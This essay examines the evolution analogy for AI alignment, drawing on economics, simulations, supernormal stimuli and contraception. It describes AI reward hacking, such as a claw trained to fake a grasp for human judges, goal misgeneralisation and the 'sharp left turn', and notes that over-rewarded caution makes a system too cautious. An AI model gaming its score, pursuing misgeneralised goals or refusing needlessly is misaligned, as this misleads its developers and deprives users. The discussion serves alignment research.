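# Evolution's partial success at shaping behaviour, and what it says about training AI systems to be safe

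## What is being compared: evolution, learning in a lifetime, and AI training

The evolution analogy, common in writing on AI safety, compares how natural selection shaped animal behaviour with how developers train AI systems. Natural selection left animals with hunger, pleasure, fear and affection, which lead them to survive and breed often enough, though far from always. AI developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to raise the score, hoping it will come to do what they intend. Researchers use the word alignment for how closely a system's motives and behaviour match its developers' intentions. They also apply the word to evolution when they ask how well animals are aligned with reproduction, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of biology one compares with which part of AI training.

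### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The variants that leave more offspring become more common over generations, without design or foresight. In *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, Boudry and Friederich call this process the only known natural mechanism that can produce functional complexity, the kind of organisation found in an eye or a brain.

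Fitness is how well an organism's genes do at leaving copies in later generations. Copies carried by relatives count too, which is why biologists often speak of inclusive fitness. For example, a ground squirrel's alarm call may get the caller eaten, but the genes behind the call can still spread if it saves enough of the caller's kin. Fitness depends on the spread of inherited traits, not on the number of DNA molecules. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post critical of the analogy, points out that an animal could duplicate its DNA several times in every cell using almost no extra resources. Animals generally don't, because the extra DNA wouldn't produce more animals.

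Writers on this subject often say that evolution "wanted" or "tried" to make animals reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, use this shorthand in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* and explain what it means. Mutation and genetic variation produced squirrels with many different preferences. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived the winter and mated in spring a little more often, so the urge spread. Evolution has no intentions, so a squirrel or a person who has no offspring isn't going against anything evolution wanted.

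The shorthand does harm when it hides the fact that a writer who says evolution failed has to supply the goal it failed at. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objected that this hardly matters, because the procedure that trains AI systems has no goals either. That is true, but unlike evolution, AI training is run by people, who have goals and can be mistaken about what they will get.

### How a genome shapes behaviour

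A genome directs the growth of a body and a brain, which then learns, rather than listing actions to perform. Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most mental tasks) models the brain as two cooperating parts. One is a learning system that takes in sensations and rewards, builds a model of the world and picks actions that it predicts will bring more reward. The other calculates how much reward to issue, along with many other duties. A reward here is a signal that makes the behaviour before it more likely.

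Suppose a child bites into a ripe fig. The sugar triggers a reward in the brain, and the child reaches for another. Within a season the child knows which tree bears figs and in which month. The genome supplied the link from sugar to reward, but it could not have supplied these facts. The child acquired them through lifetime learning, meaning the changes that experience makes in one animal's brain between birth and death. Sweetness here is a proxy for nourishment, meaning that it usually accompanies what the body needs and the brain rewards it instead.

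Evolution therefore acts on behaviour at one remove. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, lays out a single turn of the cycle. A generation is born, and its members between them go through many billions of steps of learning. Then they die, and what they learned dies with them. Differences in how many young they left shift the balance of traits slightly, and the next generation starts again from birth with marginally different brains and marginally different rewards. (Human teaching and writing let some learning outlive the learner, a large exception.)

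### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes training in general as the search for weights that make a loss function as small as possible. A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7.

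Gradient descent then nudges each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, training a large model involves billions of numbers, trillions of words and months of computing. Developers call this stage pretraining. It produces a system that can continue almost any text, including text nobody would want from an assistant.

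So the developers add reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient descent makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the pretrained model. They also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding.

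Two training failures, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, come up in nearly every argument over the analogy. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that people were training to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which developers reward a system for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. In a maze with blue doors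 and assorted red objects, the system may go to the doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects. Developers routinely hold back some data to test whether a network has merely memorised its training data, but testing on held-back mazes with red doors would never expose this mistake.

### The warning, the encouragement, and where they came from

Those who take evolution as a warning argue that selection for copying genes produced minds that want other things, such as sweet food, sex, friendship and beauty. They say training an AI system on a score resembles that selection, so the system may end up pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The difference may not show until the system has more options than it had in training.

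Others find the same history encouraging. Blind selection produced parents who mostly care for their children and people who sometimes go out of their way to help strangers, so developers, who choose how a system is scored and can inspect the results, might do at least as well. *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay in this spirit, asks whether evolution has already solved a biological version of the alignment problem. But Boudry and Friederich note that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific circumstances, and training would have to supply something with the same effect.

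The warning entered the research literature mainly through the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues studied what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for good plans. They distinguished what a thing is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, whereas a brain does. They called the outer process, such as gradient descent, the base optimiser. If it produces a system that searches, that system is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"). They used evolution and the human brain as an illustration, and gave the decision not to have children as a possible case of people's goals differing from what evolution selected for. The paper also divided alignment into outer alignment, which concerns the gap between what the developers intend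 and what the score measures, and inner alignment, which concerns the gap between the score and the goal that the trained system actually pursues.

The comparison predates the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Earlier writers had used the term "optimization daemons", which came out of discussions of humans and evolution, and which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace because they thought it was misleading. They put little weight on the comparison itself. In a footnote they called it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Humans are an existence proof in the sense that this one example shows a selection process can produce a mind whose goals differ from the criterion of selection, though it does not show how often that happens.

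Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building a superhuman AI by anything like present methods would end in human extinction. Soares summarised the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, and then people invented Oreos and Doritos. Reviewers quickly criticised the analogy. Kraus pointed out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, traced the book's basic story to writing by Yudkowsky and others, mostly from between 2005 and 2008, and argued that systems trained on human text absorb human values and ways of thinking and need not turn out alien.

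*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which followed the book, reduces the reasoning to three steps: evolution resembles the loss function in AI training; humans do not want to minimise that loss; therefore AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. Its author accepts the weak conclusion, that such a mismatch can occur, but denies that evolution supports anything stronger. That seems right for the three steps as they stand, because they go from a single case to a general rule. A stronger conclusion needs a reason to think evolution and AI training are alike in the respects that matter, and writers have differed on which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other.

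### Three ways to match the parts

| In AI training | Evolution as the training run | Evolution as the developers | The breeder as the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | no separate counterpart | evolution | the breeder |
| The score | fitness | the brain's built-in rewards | the trait the breeder wants |
| The adjusting procedure | natural selection | lifetime learning | selective breeding |
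| The trained system | a human being | an adult human being | the bred animal |

Suppose a woman enjoys sex with her partner, uses contraception and has no children. The facts about her are the same in every column, but whether anything has gone wrong, and where, depends on the column.

If evolution is the training run, she is the trained model and fitness is her score. She scores badly while acting competently, since she understands how sex leads to children and has arranged that it won't. This is goal misgeneralisation, a failure of inner alignment. The corresponding AI system would do well throughout training and then, in a world with new options, pursue something that used to accompany a good score at the expense of the score itself. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same mapping when they write that the role of humans in AI development is "that of natural selection". Modern language models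 partly fit this comparison, because gradient descent finds their inner workings and nobody can read the resulting behaviour off the weights. But gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking, whereas selection adjusts only the genome from which each new brain grows.

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, lifetime learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained system. Evolution then stands where the engineers stand. On this view the woman's learning has gone well. Her brain issues rewards for sex and closeness, and she has found a dependable way to get both. The fault, if there is one, lies in the reward function, which paid for sex when the "intended" result was children. That makes her case a failure of outer alignment, and her contraception looks like reward hacking. A failure of inner alignment would look quite different: a man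 who knows how good heroin would feel and refuses it for the sake of his daughter has acquired values that no longer track his own reward system. (The woman may be passing up reward too, if a baby would have delighted her more than she supposes. Nobody has a way to measure that.)

The two verdicts call for different remedies. Developers should work on choosing better rewards if the trouble is a badly chosen one, but that will not be enough if a system can learn the wrong goal even from a good reward. Byrnes expects hard inner alignment problems with either route and says he has no idea which would make safe AI easier to build.

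Selective breeding, unlike evolution, involves people with real intentions. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and so they choose the criterion for selection, much as developers choose what to reward. Success then depends on what the breeders wanted rather than on fitness. A spayed guide dog that leads its owner safely through traffic is a complete success to the people who bred it, though it will never have puppies. Whether the woman counts as a failure would likewise depend on whether her imaginary breeder had wanted births or affectionate couples.

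In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist argues that natural selection can be said to select for things more specific than fitness. One could insist that a farmer who breeds cows for milk is "really" breeding them for fitness, since fitness is by definition whatever got selected, but people still say "for milk". By the same usage, natural selection shaped humans to mate, hunt, gather, win allies and avoid disease, and a woman with a partner, friends and plenty of food is doing much of what selection favoured. This argument weakens the case for treating fitness as the only possible standard. However, a developer has to name the goal before training starts, while the optimist draws up the list after seeing how humans turned out, and almost any outcome will look like a success against a list made that way.

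## Hunger and pleasure: why evolution rewards proxies

Natural selection favoured mating, hunting and winning allies, and animals want these things, or something close to them, for their own sake. A hungry fox wants a vole but, as far as anyone can tell, has no idea that eating voles helps it leave descendants. People do know how food and sex lead to descendants, yet they too mostly want the food and the sex. This is puzzling at first, because an animal that cared only about descendants ought to leave more of them.

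Since the 1990s, a handful of economists have asked why humans get utility from food, warmth and sex, when getting it from offspring alone would seem to be enough. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and these economists assume that the agent picks whatever brings the most utility on average.

### Too few offspring to learn from

Evolution rewards proxies partly because offspring come too rarely for an animal to learn from them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine an animal with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. The animal tries each option once, then spends the rest of its life on whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random if they tie.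 A gives more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and a tie is equally likely, so the animal settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and on the worse option with probability 1/3.

An animal born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. Its liking spread because of how A turned out for many ancestors, whereas the animal that counts its own young has only two results to judge from. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares inborn likings to the way the chess computer Deep Blue scored positions. Deep Blue could not calculate to the end of the game, so it scored positions by which pieces were left and where they stood. A programmer could get such scores from the statistics of many complete games. A queen, for example, would score highly because players with an extra queen have usually won.

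Selection could also fix the behaviour directly, without any wanting. That works for a few simple reflexes, but the number of instructions grows quickly as the options increase. Robson points out that fixing the right choice between every pair of N foods takes N(N − 1)/2 instructions, while giving each food a value takes N. For 100 foods, that means 4,950 instructions or 100 values.

Fixed behaviour is also useless when the odds are new. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that individuals with a suitable inborn utility function can adapt quickly to odds they have never met, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probability. Real animals can also adapt well to unfamiliar odds. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. They gave up some food early on to find out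 which was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible return.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, use carrots to explain why evolution builds in tastes rather than the knowledge an animal would need to reason out what to eat. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy young. Building a brain that is born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on each part of the body would take vastly more trial and error. The individual can't work it out alone either, because it will never see enough births to connect a nutrient with healthy babies, and several generations of plenty may come before a famine.

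### Nature as employer

Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent problem. Typically, the principal is a firm's owner and the agent is its manager, who knows more about the daily business. The owner leaves the decisions to the manager and designs a contract to influence them. In 1994 the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested treating nature as the principal and the individual as the agent. Nature's "knowledge" is shorthand for traits that spread because they helped many earlier generations, such as a taste for fatty food. The individual also has information that changes too fast for inherited traits to track, such as where the prey is this morning.

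*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) works out which utility function makes the best use of both information from the evolutionary past and local information. An individual who knew both would do best by wanting only offspring. If utility could respond to every detail of the local information, the individual might as well be an automaton that gets 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. Rayo and Robson find both cases unrealistic. For example, nobody is born knowing that the match between two people's immune systems affects their children's health, but mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other.

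That leaves an individual who knows t but not s, with a utility that depends on s but not on t. Under some assumptions about how actions and circumstances combine, the following utility function leads the individual to the same choice it would make if it knew everything:

U = y + α(x, s)

The term α is a bonus or penalty for the action itself, over and above its results.

Suppose an animal must decide how many days' food to store for the winter, and its fitness falls with the square of its error. The evolutionary record points to 100 days and local signs point to 160, but the record is three times as precise. The best choice is therefore ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 160 = 115 days. The animal sees only the local signs, and it will still store 115 days' food if its utility is

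U = y − 3(x − 100)²

The penalty pulls it back from 160. In general, the penalty is multiplied by λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the evolutionary record's share of the total precision. When local signs are perfect, λ is zero and the animal pursues fitness, and when they are worthless, the inborn preference alone determines what it does.

An individual in this model still wants offspring too, which we can't say of a fox. Rayo and Robson note that the split between y and α is not unique, and that the same utility could depend on actions and circumstances alone. However the utility is written, the individual will sometimes give up expected offspring for more food.

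They also tell an anecdote about hiking on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers there are the greater danger because hikers have to cross so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. A strong inborn fear of polar bears does little harm, since hikers rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision to the hiker.

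### Rewarding what the animal misjudges

Samuelson and Swinkels show that the pleasure of an act should not match its contribution to fitness. In their model, an animal can accept an option, such as a chance to eat, or turn it down. It survives to breed with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, but it sees only unreliable signs of p and q. It values survival at 1 and failure at 0, and eating gives it an extra y whether or not it survives.

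Write Δ for the true advantage of eating, p − q, and δ for the animal's estimate of it. The animal eats whenever y + δ is above zero, though it ought to eat whenever Δ is above zero. The best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

where E stands for an average. The equation picks out the occasions on which the animal is exactly torn, and requires that eating and not eating be equally good on average across those occasions. If the animal reads the signs correctly, the best y is zero, and any pleasure in eating would only lead it astray.

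In one example, the animal knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the two look equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is better on average by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. More generally, E[Δ | δ] = 1/6 + δ/2. This is zero at δ = −1/3, so the best reward for eating is y = 1/3. The animal has a 50 per cent chance of survival without the reward and 52.5 per cent with it. An animal that also knew q would have a 55.6 per cent chance.

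So evolution favours rewarding only the part of an act's value that the animal doesn't recognise for itself. An animal that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, needs no separate pleasure in courting. The animal's error matters in close cases, where two options look almost equally good, because a small extra reward changes the decision only there. In the example, a meal that looks better by 0.6 is really better by only 0.47. An animal that mostly met such meals would overrate eating on average, but a reward for eating would still help it, because it underrates eating in the close cases.

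The worse the animal's information, the larger the reward or penalty should be. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People can put it off, but not for long, and they rarely have reliable grounds for thinking they should.

Samuelson and Swinkels are mainly interested in wants that look irrational. A steak on the grill is much harder to refuse than one a person would have to hunt for. A hunter's opinion that today's hunt is too dangerous is probably worth something, because he can observe the conditions. His opinion that food is plentiful and he can skip a meal is worth less, because famine can follow a long run of good years. If food within reach is especially tempting, his judgement has more influence on whether he hunts than on whether he eats. The drawback is that he may sit in front of a steak wishing he had never seen it. Samuelson and Swinkels insist that this conflict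 is not an evolutionary mistake. If they are right, a conflict between desire and judgement is not in itself evidence that evolution shaped behaviour badly.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utility makes up for poor prediction. But they object to the idea, which they attribute to the economists, that how much an animal likes an act is unrelated to how much the act helps it. If animals tend to underrate both the benefit of good acts and the harm of bad ones, then correcting for this makes good acts pleasant and bad ones unpleasant. Korb and Brumley also think feelings evolved before prediction, and so must have tracked fitness from the start.

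Korb and Brumley tested the idea by simulating agents that inherit a liking for one of two acts. Agents with a stronger liking tended to have more offspring when they underrated the act and fewer when they overrated it. The correlations were tiny, about 0.012 in either direction. Samuelson and Swinkels also say that acts with a large expected benefit will tend to carry a large utility, so the two sides are closer than Korb and Brumley suggest.

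### Two fruits

We can use Robson and Robalino's two options to compare the possible designs. Suppose a bird breeds ten times, always in the same valley, where a red fruit and a green fruit grow. One fruit is nourishing, and a bird that eats it for a season has 5/3 young on average, compared with 4/3 for a season on the other. The red fruit is the nourishing one in 60 per cent of valleys, and the nourishing fruit is also the sweeter one in 90 per cent. Sweetness is the local clue, because any bird can taste which fruit is sweeter in its own valley. No bird could learn within its lifetime that the sweeter fruit is usually the nourishing one, but selection can act on that pattern.

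A bird with fixed behaviour always eats the red fruit. It averages 0.6 × 5/3 + 0.4 × 4/3 = 1.53 young a season, or 15.3 over its life.

A bird that finds only offspring rewarding spends one season on each fruit, averaging 1.5 young a season, and then stays with whichever gave more. It picks the better fruit two times in three, so its other eight seasons average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 1.56 young. Over its life it has 15.4 young, hardly more than the bird that never learns.

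A bird that finds sweetness rewarding takes a bite of each fruit and, from its first season, eats the sweeter one. It averages 0.9 × 5/3 + 0.1 × 4/3 = 1.63 young a season, or 16.3 in its life. A bird that always chose the right fruit would have 16.7.

Now suppose farmers plant new varieties, and the sweeter fruit is the nourishing one in only half of the valleys, or in only one in ten.

| Young in a lifetime | Sweeter fruit nourishing in 90% of valleys | In 50% | In 10% |
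|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats red | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Finds only offspring rewarding | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Finds sweetness rewarding | 16.3 | 15.0 | 13.7 |

The taste for sweetness is the best of the three designs when the sweeter fruit is the right one in more than about 63 per cent of valleys. Below that, it does worse than the bird that counts its young, and at a slightly lower percentage it also does worse than the bird that eats only red fruit. The sweet-toothed bird finds the sweeter fruit every time in the last column, just as it does in the first, but has fewer young as a result. Selection would eventually weaken the taste, but over generations, which is too slow to help a bird alive now.

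The numbers depend heavily on how much a bird can learn in its life. A bird that cared only about offspring would almost always end up choosing the right fruit if it had hundreds of breeding seasons and time to try both fruits repeatedly, and the proxy would then lose most of its advantage.

### Simulations in which the rewards evolve

While the economists prove which reward would be best, computer scientists have let rewards evolve or searched for good ones. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated artificial organisms whose only feedback came from natural selection. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) summarises the method. Each organism inherits the starting weights of two neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that evaluates how things are going. The evaluating network stays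 fixed for life and plays the role of hunger and pleasure, and the acting network learns from its evaluations. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that lasted until the end of the simulation.

Learning can only help if the inborn motives used to evaluate behaviour are somehow related to fitness. Batali and Grundy (1996) therefore argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the system of motives has to evolve along with the behaviour.

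Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the question more precisely. They define the best reward function as

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole life history of an agent that learns from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The average is over many environments, and "arg max" means the r for which that average is highest. A reward equal to fitness is one of the candidates, so the best reward must do at least as well. The experiment tested whether another reward would do better.

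The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two randomly chosen corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it during the one step when the box was half open. At each step, an open box had a one in ten chance of closing again. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps and held food for the next 10,000.

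In both versions, the best reward was for seeing a half-open box as well as for eating. Where food was available throughout, eating brought up to 0.7, and a half-open box brought 0.1 or 0.2 even to an agent that was still hungry. Agents with such rewards opened boxes for the sake of opening them. When the boxes were empty at first, this play taught them where the boxes were and how to get from one to the other, so they were ready when the food arrived. They ended up running back and forth and eating from both boxes. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

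Some of the 54,000 rewards led agents to keep both boxes open for even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

A reward for opening boxes helped because the agent's life was short. Its learning method eventually finds the best behaviour, so with an endless life it should have learned to feed itself about as well from a reward for eating alone. The benefit also depended on the environments used in the search. If the boxes had stayed empty for good, the same agents would have kept opening them.

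Singh and colleagues think that curiosity in animals has a similar origin. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that exploring leads to food.

### Exaggerated stimuli

The rules of the simulated grid stayed fixed during the search, but in nature they change. Abrantes and colleagues point out that each animal's fitness depends on what other animals do, and those animals are evolving too, so the best reward keeps changing and selection keeps adjusting towards it. Some gap between reward and fitness is therefore normal, even where people have changed nothing.

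The gap is easiest to see when an animal meets something its ancestors never met. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, meaning that it triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. No parent gull ever looked like the rod, so selection had never favoured chicks that ignored it.

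In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described a worse case from Western Australia, where male jewel beetles were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass, like a female's wing covers but much larger. Like the bird in the last column of the table, a male on a bottle has found what his preferences point to but will have no young from it.

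It is hard to tell from such cases how often proxies fail, though, because researchers are more likely to publish a report of a beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle than of one mating with another beetle.

Sugar is the standard human example. Sweetness used to indicate useful energy, but factories now make sweets with far more energy than most buyers need and artificial sweeteners with almost none. Knowing this doesn't remove the craving. Samuelson and Swinkels describe people's struggle with food as a three-way mismatch between abundance, modern knowledge about diet and an out-of-date utility function.

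Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that even an observer who knows which proxy evolution rewarded can't predict what the animal will seek out once it can make whatever it likes. In his example, someone who knew only that human ancestors needed energy and salt might predict that their descendants would most enjoy bear fat with honey and salt, but few people would have guessed a frozen food like ice cream.

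I think this is half right, one might say; but a rough prediction was available all along.

Anyone who knew that people like sugar and fat could have predicted that sweet, fatty food would sell, even without foreseeing the invention of the freezer. Such a general prediction is less reassuring when the details matter. They matter little for dessert, but they matter more for a bird choosing between two sweet fruits, one of which has little nutritional value.

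### An agent that can state the goal

All of these arguments for proxies start from an agent that can't work out what leads to descendants. In the economists' models, an agent with full understanding no longer needs proxies. Samuelson and Swinkels find that the utility attached to the proxy falls to zero for an agent that reads the signs correctly, and Rayo and Robson find that a fully informed individual does best when its utility is simply its reproductive success. A language model can state its developers' goal, sometimes in more detail than they have written down.

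The fruit example gives the same result. A bird that wants only to have young, and knows whether sweeter fruit is better or worse for that, has 16.3 young in either case, because it eats the sweeter fruit when sweeter is better and the less sweet fruit when the link is reversed. A bird that simply likes sweetness drops to 13.7 when the link is reversed.

In a simulation, Abrantes and colleagues rewarded agents directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including the copies in relatives. In two simple environments, these agents became better at surviving and passing on their genes than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The researchers say this kind of reward is possible only in a simulation, because it has to come from outside the agent.

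This is encouraging for developers, but stating a goal is different from wanting it. A biologist can explain inclusive fitness and still want dessert. In the economists' models, the principal can install any utility function, whereas developers can only reward behaviour and see what the system comes to pursue. Robson thinks utility evolved before a high degree of intelligence, since the brain's reward centres lie in much older structures than those that do the reasoning. Language models, by contrast, acquire much of their understanding in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. This gives developers an opportunity evolution never had, to train a system to pursue a goal it already understands, but the economists' proofs don't guarantee that training will do this.

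A system can also understand a goal but misjudge what serves it. For example, it may be able to define good medical advice but misjudge which of two treatments is better. Rewarding some intermediate step can then help, just as a taste for food helps an animal that misjudges famine. Samuelson and Swinkels's result implies, though, that such a reward should correct only for the system's own errors and should shrink as the system improves. If developers keep rewarding cautious answers just as strongly after the system has learned when caution is needed, it will become too cautious.

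Developers also have a small-sample problem. It takes a year to find out whether a year of advice left patients healthier, and the result is hard to trace to any one reply. So developers score what they can check today, such as whether a rater liked the answer or whether the code passed its tests. Even a system that understands the goal perfectly then learns from a proxy, because its developers can't measure the goal quickly enough. Reward hacking may also be easier for such a system than for a beetle, because the system may understand exactly where the score differs from the goal.

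## Contraception and falling birth rates

People are the only animals known to understand what natural selection favoured in them. People who have taken a biology course can explain how sex leads to descendants and still use condoms without feeling any contradiction. Pessimists about AI cite this example more often than any other from biology.

### The pessimists' argument

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, starts with apes that could not think about fitness at all. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both habits served fitness well. Their descendants then became able to reason about fitness, and could have begun to eat and have sex for its sake. They invented condoms instead, and Soares expects that they would fight anyone who tried to remove their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate fitness by hand. His argument comes down to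 four claims:

1. Natural selection favoured fitness, and for a long time the motives it produced served fitness well.
2. Humans became able to understand fitness and to pursue it directly.
3. They kept their old motives anyway, and new technology lets them satisfy those motives at the expense of fitness.
4. AI training is similar enough for the same thing to happen to AI systems.

Soares explains the third claim by a difference between abilities and goals. A mind can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different situations, because arithmetic and physics work the same way everywhere. A mind that keeps improving will therefore learn them whatever it wants. He sees nothing comparable that would draw its goals towards those its makers intended. He notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their love of food with a concern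 for fitness. He expects AI systems to reach a point, which he calls the "sharp left turn", where their abilities carry over to situations far outside their training but their good behaviour does not.

He grants that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust their training. He also separates two claims that critics tend to conflate. The first is that people do not maximise fitness, which he hopes nobody disputes. The second, which he sees as more open to argument, is that the future would go badly if AI systems cared about human good only in the way that people care about fitness.

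In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that evolution came close enough, since most people want children and love the ones they have. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness, lives longer and keeps the same personality. They expect that nearly all parents would come to accept such a treatment once it had proved safe and cheap, even though it would remove every copy of their genes from the child. They fear that an AI system that cared about kindness in the way parents care about genes would eventually find something that relates to kindness as birth control relates to fitness.

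The treatment doesn't exist, so this is only a plausible guess about what parents would do. Birth rates and sperm banks provide evidence about what people already do.

### Birth rates and sperm banks

In the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, the United Nations put world fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about five in the 1960s. In more than half of all countries, the rate was below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady in the long run. The UN expected the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly.

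These figures are weaker evidence of evolution's failure to shape behaviour than they seem. For most of prehistory the human population grew very slowly, if at all, which means the average woman had only about two children who lived to have children of their own, however many she gave birth to. Today's average woman has 2.3 children, most of whom will grow up, so she is reproducing about as successfully as her distant ancestors did.

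A couple in a rich country who wanted as many descendants as possible could probably raise eight children, but most couples there stop at one or two. This is the gap that matters to the pessimists, because it shows that people aren't trying to have as many descendants as they can.

The gap is far wider for a man who could donate sperm. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children. That would be 500 times as many as a father of two, for much less work. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas a population of fitness-seekers would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for the chance to donate.

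Not every man could follow the Dutch donor's example. Every child has one mother, so the number of births depends on how many children women are willing to bear, and if all men queued at the sperm banks, the average man would have no more children than he has now. The fact that men don't queue is therefore good evidence about what they want, but it isn't evidence that humanity as a whole is missing out on billions of births.

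A few people seem to want descendants more than almost anything else. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate, Jacob Cannell mentions men who donate sperm for little or no pay, and others who have committed serious crimes to father more children. His opponent, TekhneMakre, accepts these examples and adds women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks there are very few such people. TekhneMakre also reports feeling revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up of copies of oneself, which is an odd reaction for someone seeking genetic fitness.

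### Modern people as a separate training run

Pope objects that the use of contraception does not show how a trained AI system would behave in a new environment. The comparison would require people who grew up in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one, but nobody did this. Modern people have learned from modern surroundings since birth, so Pope regards them and their ancestors as the products of two separate training runs. Developers who trained the same network twice on different data would expect the two systems to behave differently.

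He adds that the brain's own training signal, which combines rewards with errors in predicting what the senses will report, does not include fitness. Our ancestors also had no concept of fitness, so rewards could not have strengthened their thoughts about it. On this account, it would be astonishing if people did pursue fitness. Pope thinks the mismatch follows directly from having a slow process that shapes the rewards and a fast one that learns from them, and that AI developers have no reason to copy this arrangement.

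Some people did move from one environment to the other, however. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. Their tastes and hopes had formed before then, and although they were still learning, it seems unlikely that the pill made them want fewer pregnancies. They had probably wanted this for some time and now had a reliable way to get it. This is close to what Soares describes, where the old motives persist but a new option changes what they lead to.

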